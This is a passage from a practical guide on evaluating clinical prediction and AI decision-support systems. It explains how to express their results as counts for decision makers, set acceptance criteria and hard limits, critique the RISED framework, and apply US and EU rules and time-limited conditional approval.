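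Part of the reason may be that officers did not act on correct advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious alerts and judged 92% of the advice to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts thought the officer's choice to follow or disregard the advice was justified in just 28.4% of cases. The assistant did improve the quality of written notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, so an evaluation that measured only those would have looked much more favourable.

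Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers rather than patients because an officer would probably remember the assistant's advice when seeing the next patient. An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. A configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the assistant, affecting 45 consultations before staff noticed and corrected it. Such errors are a good reason to log who sees each output.

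HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports a study in which only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. In the review by Jain and colleagues, neither of the two trials that measured outcomes important to patients found a benefit from the AI.

A randomised trial is warranted when wrong advice could do serious harm, or when the system will spread to many sites because of an unproven benefit. It is probably excessive for a tool that sorts documents staff will read anyway. The number of patients needed can be an obstacle. The Kenyan trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but its researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths, could take more than 100,000 patients.

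If an organisation cannot install the system at all its sites at once, it can draw lots to decide which sites start first and compare them with those still waiting. This is often a cheaper way to get a fair comparison.

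## How should the results be explained to those who decide?

By the end of a trial, the team has far more results than a board or senior manager can absorb. *AI Metrics Taxonomy Aims to Standardise Medical Evaluation* (2026) describes a catalogue of 207 performance measures for medical AI alone. The team has to pick out the few results that bear on the decision, which is usually whether to approve, approve with limits, delay or refuse.

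It helps to ask the decision maker, before testing starts, what would change their mind. A hospital director might refuse a system that needs an extra nurse on every shift, limit one to the units that have tested it, and delay one if nobody can tell whether it finds more patients than staff already do. Findings on those points belong on the first page, and results that could not change the decision can go in an appendix.

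### Counts beside current practice

A manager who reads "60% sensitivity and 94% specificity" cannot easily picture what will happen on the ward. Counts are clearer, but they need a comparison with current practice, because staff already recognise some events without help.

In the 10,000-case example, suppose staff working alone check 400 patients and recognise 120 of the 300 events in time. During a silent trial, the team can record which patients staff and the system each pick out. In this example, both pick out the same 90 patients who deteriorate and the same 82 who do not.

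| Per 10,000 patients | Staff alone | System alone | Staff with the system | Change for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients to check | 400 | 762 | 990 | +590 |
| Events found in time | 120 | 180 | 210 | +90 |
| Needless checks | 280 | 582 | 780 | +500 |
| Events missed | 180 | 120 | 90 | −90 |

The system raises 180 correct alerts, but staff would have recognised half of those patients without it. A vendor who quotes the 180 therefore reports twice the real gain. Also, although about one alert in four is correct, staff make between six and seven extra checks for each additional event they find.

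If 100 patients arrive each day, staff would make about six extra checks a day and find about one more patient who is deteriorating. At ten minutes a check, that takes an hour of nursing time. The decision maker can then judge whether finding one more such patient is worth five or six needless checks, without needing to know what specificity means.

The figures for staff with the system are correct only if staff keep looking for patients whom the system does not flag. The system misses 30 of the 120 events that staff now recognise. If staff came to rely on the alerts and overlooked those 30, the gain would fall from 90 events to 60.

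### Putting the other results into words

A useful way to explain calibration is to state how often the event happens when the system gives a risk of 20%. When the model that overstated risk gave that figure, the event happened 8 times in 100. A manager could not have worked that out from the model's expected calibration error of 0.038.

Stability can also be expressed as a number of people. If the average flip rate is 2%, two retrained versions of the model would classify about 200 of the 10,000 patients differently. If each version raised 762 alerts, about 100 of each version's alerts would go to patients the other did not flag, so whether those patients get an alert depends on the training run.

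To explain how well a system generalises, a list works better than a score. The list should give each place where the system has been tested, with the dates, the number of events and who ran the test, and then the places and groups on which it has not been tested.

The AUROC is best left to the appendix. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, argue that it offers no practical guidance to a clinician who has just received an alert. It can also make a model look perfect when it isn't. In the kidney-disease study by Eniolade, logistic regression had an AUROC of 1.00 on the Indian test set but classified 14 of the 23 healthy patients as ill, because most of its probabilities were above the decision threshold. The number needed to evaluate, about four alerts per event in the 10,000-case example, is easier to use. Rajkomar, Dai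 and colleagues (2018), in *Reply*, call it a commonly accepted measure of clinical relevance.

### How people read numbers and documents

Experiments support the use of counts. In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998), Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians to work out how likely a disease was after a positive test. The physicians answered correctly 10% of the time when the problem used percentages and 46% when it used natural frequencies, which are counts from a single group of people. A reader given counts only has to compare 180 correct alerts with 762 total alerts, rather than combine a base rate of 3%, a sensitivity of 60% and a false alarm rate of 6%.

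A brief that presents results as counts should also state the answer they lead to, for instance that about one alert in four is correct. *Meta-analysis of the effect of natural frequencies on Bayesian reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined results from 35 papers. On average, about 4% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems when the figures were percentages and 24% when they were counts (natural frequencies), so most people got them wrong even with counts.

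Teams sometimes leave out margins of error because they fear that decision makers will lose confidence. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with five experiments and 5,780 participants. Stating uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. The participants were members of the public reading facts such as unemployment figures, so managers deciding on a contract may react differently. Even so, the results give little reason to leave out the uncertainty, and some reason to state it as a range, such as "between 74 and 106", rather than writing "there is some uncertainty".

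There is less evidence on how clinicians read technical results. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and showed them three kinds of model documentation. Clinicians found the AUROC difficult and wanted measures related to their decisions. They also wanted to know which patients had supplied the training data, so they could compare them with their own patient. Participants thought none of the three formats was enough on its own, and preferred a short summary with optional detail underneath. The sample was small, and all the clinicians worked in specialist centres. The interviews recorded what people said they wanted, which may not be what helps them decide well.

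A larger experiment suggests that explanations cannot make up for a faulty model. About 450 doctors, nurses and physician assistants assessed cases of acute respiratory failure, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* reports that an unbiased model raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points when it came with explanations of its output, while a biased model made clinicians significantly less accurate even when they could see the explanations. An organisation therefore shouldn't approve a doubtful system on the grounds that users will notice its mistakes.

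### Model cards and the Model Facts label

A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). The card's sections cover the model's details, intended use, relevant groups and conditions, measures, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups, not just as an average.

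Sendak and colleagues designed the Model Facts label for clinicians. Their team had built a model that predicts death in hospital, to prompt early conversations about the goals of care. Somebody asked whether it could also help choose patients for intensive care. The question reminded them of an earlier model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. Those patients had survived because hospitals sent them to intensive care, so using the model to decide who needed less care would have endangered them.

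The label fits on one page. It gives the model's name, location and version, a summary, how the model calculates its score, its performance, directions for use, warnings and other information. The example label is for a sepsis model, and its warnings are specific:

- Use the model only in settings where somebody has evaluated it.
- Do not use it after a patient's first episode of sepsis.
- Do not use it in intensive care without further evaluation.
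- Do not let it assign treatment automatically.

Each new site needs its own label with local results, and the label needs updating as the model changes.

Sendak and colleagues drew partly on the drug facts box, which shows a medicine's benefits and harms in a small table, for their Model Facts label. Researchers have tested the drug facts box in randomised trials. In one, by Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009), 68% of people who saw the box chose the more effective of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw standard advertising information. The Model Facts label had no such evidence when it appeared, and Mingels and colleagues still describe it as not thoroughly tested.

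Documentation is often incomplete where a buyer most needs it. In *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, while the evaluation and limitations sections were among the most neglected. Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) found that Epic's documentation for 12 of its prediction models covered a median of 39% of the items requested by 15 reporting guidelines.

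Model cards are also not yet widespread, although groups such as the Coalition for Health AI promote them, according to *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI in clinical practice* (2026), a European interview study. The coalition has published a draft *Applied Model Card Template* (2024).

### What US rules require

Since January 2025, US rules have required developers of certified health record software to show users 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool they supply. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among these who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its training data, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. A new rule, HTI-5, removes this requirement from 28 December 2026. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that the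 rule also ends the related duty to manage the tools' risks.

When it proposed the change, the office responsible cited developers who reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information (ASTP/ONC, 2025). The office had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at any of the attributes. It had once predicted that better sepsis models alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years, but now believed the expected benefits were not appearing.

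The lack of demonstrated benefit is a fair point, but the evidence is thin because the requirement was less than a year old at the time and hospitals seldom publish how they choose software. According to Nonalgorithmic, most public comments opposed the removal, and some argued that the label's real readers were the teams that buy and oversee these tools, not bedside clinicians.

Separate guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), covers which software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends meeting this condition by stating the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the developer built and validated the algorithm. FDA Law Blog's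 *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that these recommendations are largely the same as in 2022.

A US hospital can no longer count on receiving the full set of attributes, so it should ask for them in the purchase contract and again with each update, as Nonalgorithmic advises. The contract should also state how the vendor makes money. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments and receive part of the savings from denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them.

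### A specimen one-page brief

The hospital and all the figures in this brief are invented. The brief uses the 10,000-case example and assumes the hospital has already completed a silent trial.

| Deterioration alert, version 2.1 | Brief for the hospital's medical director |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Whether to start live alerts in the acute medical unit |
| Recommendation | Approve with limits: one unit, three months, alerts shown for a random half of patients |
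| What the system does | Asks a nurse to check a patient who may deteriorate within 24 hours. It does not choose treatment. |
| Current practice | Of every 10,000 patients, 300 deteriorate. Staff recognise 120 of them in time. |
| Expected change | Staff would find 90 more (likely range 74 to 106) and make 500 more needless checks. They would still miss 90. |
| Workload | At full use, about six extra checks a day, or one hour of nursing time |
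| Meaning of a 20% risk | Of 210 patients with a score near 20%, 40 deteriorated (19 in 100). |
| Effect of retraining | About 100 of the 762 alerts would go to different patients. |
| Where we tested it | On 10,000 adults in this unit, from 2 March to 9 June 2026 |
| Where nobody has tested it | Surgical wards, intensive care, children |
| Unresolved | Patients under 40: the system caught 5 of 12 events, so its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 15% to 72%. |
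| Not yet known | Whether earlier checks lead to better outcomes. The three-month trial may not be long enough to show this. |
| What would change our advice | No nurse available at night, or a vendor update before the start date |
| Prepared by | The data scientist and the unit's senior nurse, who both agree with the recommendation |

The data scientist supplies the counts, the ranges and the results on calibration, retraining and groups. The senior nurse supplies the figures for current practice, the time each check takes and the staffing at night. They should agree on what counts as finding a patient "in time", because the main comparison depends on it. If they disagree about the recommendation, the brief should give both views.

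Before sending the brief, its writers can test it on a colleague who took no part in the evaluation. If that person cannot say how many alerts are false or where the system remains untested, the brief needs rewriting.

### Questions for the decision maker

A decision maker doesn't need technical training to find the weak points in a proposal.

| Question | What a good answer contains | What a weak answer sounds like |
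|---|---|---|
| What will somebody do differently because of this system? | A specific action, who takes it and how much time they have | "It gives staff better insight." |
| How does it compare with what we do now? | Events found, needless checks and misses, with and without the system | "It is 93% accurate." |
| When it says 20%, how often does the event happen? | A count from recent local cases, with a range | "The AUROC is excellent." |
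| Where has it been tested, and by whom? | Places, dates, numbers of events, and a list of untested settings | "Hundreds of hospitals use it." |
| For whom does it work less well? | Results for groups chosen in advance, including unresolved ones | "We found no bias." |
| How many people would get a different answer from a retrained version? | A count from retraining, or from running two versions side by side | "The same input always gives the same output." |
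| Who will deal with the alerts? | Alerts per shift, minutes per alert, and the agreement of the team concerned | "Staff will fit it in." |
| How could these results be wrong? | Checks for leakage, doubts about the labels, and the number of cases left out | "We followed best practice." |
| What would make you advise against it? | A result that the team wrote down before the test | "We are confident it will work." |
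| How is the vendor paid, and what must it tell us about updates? | The payment terms, and a contract clause on notice and documentation | "That is commercially sensitive." |

"We do not know, and it would take six weeks to find out" can be a good answer to most of these questions. The decision maker can then weigh a six-week delay against the risk of deploying without the information.

### Reporting an inconclusive result

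Suppose the hospital had tested the system on only 1,000 patients, and it had caught 18 of 30 events. The hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 50%. The measured sensitivity is 60%, but the data are compatible with anything from about 42% to 78%, so the hospital still can't tell whether the system meets the requirement.

The brief should state this directly and give the range, the requirement and what it would take to settle the question. Writing that sensitivity was "not significantly below 50%" would be true but misleading, because it was not significantly above 50% either. Calling the result "promising" would also be misleading, because it could lead readers to treat the 60% as established.

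If the true sensitivity is 60%, a test with about 190 events would have an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 50%. To observe the additional 160 events it needs, the hospital would have to include about 5,300 more patients, which would take eight weeks at 100 patients a day. If the system would help staff find an extra 30% of events, as in the larger example, they would recognise about 48 fewer patients in time during those eight weeks. If the system falls short of the requirement, waiting would spare staff several hundred needless checks and false reassurance.

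## What should stop a deployment, and who has the say?

An organisation should write down its acceptance criteria, the results a system must achieve to be used, before anyone sees the test results. The hospital with the inconclusive test had set its minimum sensitivity at 50% in advance, so it knew that it needed more data. If it had seen the result first, catching 18 of 30 events might have looked good enough.

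After a year's work on a project, people can usually find a measure on which it did well. Suppose an inadequate system has a 10% chance of passing each of five independent tests by luck. If the team can choose afterwards which test counts, the system has a 41% chance of passing. The current text of the EU's AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 9*, guards against this by requiring developers of high-risk systems to test them before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

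### Setting the bar

The deterioration alert would help staff find 90 more events per 10,000 patients, at the cost of 500 more needless checks. Before the test, the hospital might have written these criteria:

| Starting point | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Harm of errors | At most nine extra needless checks for each extra event found |
| Current practice | At least 50 more events found than the 120 that staff find alone |
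| Simple baseline | At most nine extra needless checks for each event found beyond those that a breathing-rate rule would find |

The system meets the first two criteria. It leads to between five and six needless checks per extra event found, and the whole likely range for extra events, 74 to 106, is above 50. But suppose that flagging every patient who breathes unusually fast would help staff find 75 more events with 300 more needless checks. Compared with that rule, the system finds only 15 more events for 200 more needless checks, or about 13 per event, so it fails. A comparison with current practice alone would not have shown that the breathing rule could provide most of the benefit with far fewer needless checks.

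Each criterion should also state which patients it covers, how certain the result must be and what happens if the system fails. The organisation can change a badly chosen threshold, but it should record the reason and test the system on new cases.

### Limits that no average can offset

Some weaknesses are acceptable if the system is strong elsewhere. A hospital might accept more alerts in return for finding more patients, or a slightly lower AUROC in return for more stable scores. Others should stop the deployment however good the other results are. Examples are very low sensitivity in one age group, a missed case in a targeted test of the most dangerous conditions, or a night shift with nobody to answer alerts.

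Combining all the measures into one score removes this distinction. A system that scores 100, 100, 95 and 90 on four measures but catches only 35% of events among young patients still averages 84. Eniolade's kidney-disease checklist had this weakness, since every classifier earned points for its public code. Article 9 avoids it by requiring both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk to be acceptable.

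The list of hard limits should be short, because each one can stop a good system by chance. A system with a 90% chance of passing each of eight independent tests has a 43% chance of passing all of them.

### How RISED reaches a verdict

RISED, the framework by Bellibatlu and colleagues whose test of input changes was discussed earlier, implements acceptance criteria in software across five dimensions. Its "sensitivity" is unrelated to the usual meaning of the term, the share of events caught.

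| Dimension | Main test | Default limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Average share of decisions that change when inputs change slightly | Below 5% |
| Inclusivity | Gap between the highest and lowest AUROC of any group | At most 0.05 |
| Sensitivity | Largest share of decisions that change when the threshold moves | At most 10% |
| Equity | Correlation between scores and a separate measure of need | At least 0.70 (advisory) |
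| Deployability | Time to score all the test cases | At most half a second |

For the first three, the software resamples the test cases 1,000 times to get a 95% interval. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is within the limit, "fail" if the whole interval is outside it, and "inconclusive" if the interval includes the limit. Secondary tests cover matters such as calibration within groups, and the software adjusts for running eight tests at once.

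The "inconclusive" verdict is the most useful part of this design because it distinguishes a system that performs badly from a test that is too small to tell. Under the same rule, a system with a true sensitivity of 60% would pass a 50% threshold about 94% of the time with 300 events, but only about 18% of the time with 30.

Bellibatlu and colleagues applied RISED to one synthetic and six real health datasets, and to three credit and income datasets. The table shows the main results for XGBoost, a common type of model for tabular data, on the health datasets, and the corresponding results on the other three.

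| Dataset and outcome | AUROC | Input flips | AUROC gap | Threshold flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patients | 0.96 | 6.4%, fail | 0.059, inconclusive | 19.9%, fail |
| Cleveland, heart disease | 0.87 | 7.8%, inconclusive | 0.118, inconclusive | 34.4%, fail |
| 130 US hospitals, readmission of diabetes patients | 0.64 | 0.04%, pass | 0.262, fail | 49.1%, fail |
| 2024 health interviews, heart disease | 0.84 | 1.1%, pass | 0.328, fail | 22.5%, fail |
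| 2023 health interviews, diabetes | 0.84 | 1.7%, pass | 0.183, fail | 32.5%, fail |
| 2021–2023 health examinations, diabetes | 0.96 | 2.7%, pass | 0.075, inconclusive | 9.8%, inconclusive |
| 2024 telephone survey, heart disease | 0.77 | 3.6%, pass | 0.233, fail | 64.2%, fail |
| German credit | 0.66 | 0.9%, pass | 0.059, inconclusive | 88.5%, fail |
| Adult income | 0.89 | 1.2%, pass | 0.108, fail | 33.9%, fail |
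| US census income | 0.87 | 2.1%, pass | 0.053, inconclusive | 39.4%, fail |

No model passed on every dimension. Speed was never a problem on the health datasets, where the slowest run of these models took 6.6 milliseconds. The advisory equity result depended heavily on how need was measured. For the diabetes patients, the correlation was 0.15 with the recorded outcome and 0.76 with earlier hospital stays, which the model already used as an input.

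### Are RISED's defaults sensible?

The threshold test produced the most failures, but probably few of them are faults. The demonstration moved the threshold from 50% to values between 10% and 90%. Lowering it to 10% means accepting nine false alerts per event instead of one, and any organisation that changed its priorities that much would expect to flag different people. A well-calibrated model fails this test whenever more than a tenth of its cases have a true risk between 10% and 50%, which is common in medicine.

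A useless model can pass all three tests in the results table. A model that gave every case a risk of 3% would identify no patients, but its decisions would stay the same across that range of thresholds. Its AUROC would be 0.5 in every group, so the gap between groups would be zero, and changing the inputs would not affect its output. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that good verdicts are not sufficient for deployment, and intend RISED to come before a silent trial and an analysis of net benefit.

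A secondary, more practical test measures the share of cases within five percentage points of the threshold. The default limit is 15%, and all six real health datasets passed. This suggests that small adjustments around 50% would change few decisions, although a hospital would rarely wait for a 50% risk before acting.

The unrealistic threshold of 50% also makes the best reliability result less impressive. Judging by the model's Brier score, only about 11% of the diabetes patients were readmitted, so few scores were probably near 50%, and small changes in the inputs would rarely flip a decision. At a threshold of 10%, many more decisions might flip.

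Bellibatlu and colleagues blame the 64.2% result in the telephone survey on two missing inputs, blood pressure and cholesterol. That may be part of the reason, but a higher base rate also puts more scores between 10% and 50%, and 21.1% of the telephone respondents had heart disease, compared with 7.5% in the 2024 interviews.

A model can exceed the limit on AUROC gaps because the groups contain different mixes of cases, or by chance, since the gap between the best and worst groups tends to grow as more groups are compared. If ten groups had the same true AUROC and each estimate had a standard error of 0.03, the expected gap would be about 0.09, which is above the limit. In the 2024 interviews, two of the groups had only about 14 and 26 people. Without them, the gap fell from 0.328 to 0.221, still well above the limit.

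Bellibatlu and colleagues chose the limits by analogy with published conventions, not by deriving them from the harm of errors. For example, the AUROC limit reflects the "spirit" of an FDA plan, and the 10% limit on threshold flips rests on their own view of what counts as a substantial change. They describe the defaults as starting points that users should adjust. The choice of limit can determine whether a model passes. On the synthetic data, the model failed the input test at a limit of 5% and passed at 7.5%. They have not yet tested the framework with the teams that deploy clinical systems.

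An organisation could therefore use the same three verdicts and intervals, but set its own limits at the threshold it will actually use. Many threshold flips are a reason to ask who chose the threshold and why, rather than to refuse the system.

### Should a number decide?

Numerical limits are harder to argue away when a launch date is close. They also let an organisation hold two vendors to the same standard, and setting them exposes disagreements about what is acceptable while there is still time to settle them. Researchers at Princeton University who measured the reliability of agents want thresholds to inform AI deployment decisions as they do in aviation, where the targets a system must meet depend on the consequences of failure.

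The main objection is that a developer can meet a numerical limit without making the system more dependable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises an older study by a Stanford laboratory that tested this on more than 500 image models. The models recognised animal species, cancer in medical images or types of land use. The researchers measured five properties:

- accuracy on images like the training images
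- accuracy on slightly different images
- recognition of images unlike any in training
- calibration
- resistance to deliberate tampering

Almost every change to the training improved only one of the five properties. For example, adding edited copies of the training images helped with slightly different images but did not clearly improve calibration. Properties that nobody measured might therefore not improve. The exception was starting from a model already trained on other data, which improved several properties at once but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar images. CSET's summary concludes that a single technical specification for reliability would be a mistake.

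The study covered only image models, but its result fits the earlier finding that models with the same accuracy can differ in other ways. The result is a good reason not to approve a system just because it passed a few tests, but a weaker reason to disregard a failed test, since a system that misses two-thirds of events in young patients has a serious problem whatever its other scores are.

A reasonable compromise is to block the launch if the system fails any hard limit, but not to approve it automatically if it passes. The decision maker still has to consider what the tests left out. Anyone who overrides a failed limit should give signed, written reasons, and should not be the project's sponsor.

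### Who may say no?

A limit has little force if only the people who want the system to launch can enforce it. Banks have long experience with this problem. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued on 17 April 2026, calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. It replaced SR 11-7, which banks had used since 2011.

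Under SR 26-2, a bank validates a model by checking whether its design and assumptions make sense, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor it after launch. Validation normally happens before first use, but if an urgent need forces a bank to start earlier, it should tell those involved about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. The same principles apply to models from vendors, even when the vendor keeps the code secret. The regulators care more about the rigour of the review than about which department does it.

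The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. They expect it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A bank that assessed only its own losses could overlook the harm to a customer whose account it wrongly froze.

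SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls. The guidance therefore covers a conventional fraud model but not an AI customer-service agent that issues refunds, though the principle of effective challenge suits both. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of US national banks, announced plans to ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI.

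Any organisation can apply that principle by writing down who may refuse, and on what grounds:

- The validator, who did not build the system and gains nothing from its launch, can block it if it fails a hard limit or if the test was unsound.
- The head of the operations team can block it if there are not enough staff to act on its outputs.
- The decision maker can refuse it for any reason, but can override a block only in writing and with the agreement of the board or an equivalent body.

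A small clinic may have nobody who is both qualified and independent. It could exchange reviews with another clinic or pay an outside expert, as long as the expert's fee doesn't depend on the answer.

### What the EU and the FDA require

Regulators also have a say, but neither the EU nor the FDA sets a general minimum accuracy. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness for high-risk AI systems. The FDA regulates medical devices, not AI in general, and judges each device on evidence about its intended use.

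| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | FDA, medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Appropriate level; the instructions must state the level and the measures used | No general minimum; depends on the device and its intended use |
| Robustness | As resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies | No general minimum; part of the case for the device |
| Documentation | Technical file that demonstrates compliance | Marketing submission and labelling |
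| Position in early December 2026 | These duties do not apply yet | Device law applies; some AI guidance is unfinished |

An EU regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cobalt, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The amendment also gives smaller companies a simpler form for the technical file. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people well enough to justify limiting some of the Act's duties.

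Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Companies that follow the EU's official "harmonised" standards can presume they comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one such published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others were still in development, so developers had no official standard for what counts as "appropriate" accuracy.

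In the United States, the FDA issued draft guidance in January 2025 on what manufacturers should submit for devices that contain AI. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the draft recommends clear labelling of how the AI works and its limitations, and emphasises reducing bias. The FDA has put the final version on its B-list, the second tier of its guidance priorities. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance topics for fiscal year 2027.

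Guidance on updates is further along, since the FDA has finalized its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that a manufacturer can describe planned changes in its original application and then make them without applying again each time. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

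For generative AI, the FDA (2026) has so far published only a discussion paper, in August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA's proposal to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber, which represents device makers among others, supports the idea but wants it refined. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments with competing advice.

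A regulator's approval doesn't prove that a system meets a hospital's needs. The hospital can ask the vendor now for the accuracy levels and measures that EU law will later require, and compare them with its own criteria.

### Approval with conditions

If a system passes its hard limits but important questions remain, the organisation can approve it for a narrow use and a short time, rather than approving it for full use or refusing it. The specimen brief for the deterioration alert, for example, recommended running it in one unit for three months, with alerts for a random half of patients.

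The length of the approval should depend on how quickly evidence accumulates. At 100 patients a day, three months would provide about 9,000 patients, half of them with hidden alerts. That half would include about 135 events, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about 8 percentage points. A two-week approval would expire before there were enough events for a useful estimate.

The approval should also list what would bring the review forward. For the deterioration alert, the list might look like this:

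| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 185 or more than 272 alerts per 3,000 patients | Check the data feeds and the mix of patients |
| No score for more than 5% of patients | Pause until the team finds the cause |
| A wrong or missing alert contributes to serious harm | Pause and investigate |
| A vendor update or new laboratory equipment | Run silently and repeat the main tests |
| A request to use the system on another ward | New approval with a local test |
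| No nurse available to answer alerts | Switch off the alerts for that shift |

The limits in the first row come from the silent trial, which had 762 alerts per 10,000 patients, or about 229 per 3,000. If alerts occurred independently, a month's count would fall outside the range by chance about once in 300 months. Real alerts cluster, so the team may have to widen the limits after the first few months.

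The hospital can also use the FDA's idea of agreeing on changes in advance. It might let the data scientist adjust the calibration without new approval if the new version passes the original criteria on recent cases. A new threshold would need approval, because it changes how many patients staff must check.

Temporary approvals tend to become permanent when nobody has time for the review. To prevent this, the alerts should stop on the expiry date unless the decision maker renews the approval. Stopping them could be dangerous if staff depend on them, so the hospital should schedule the review several weeks before that date and make sure the ward can still work without the system.
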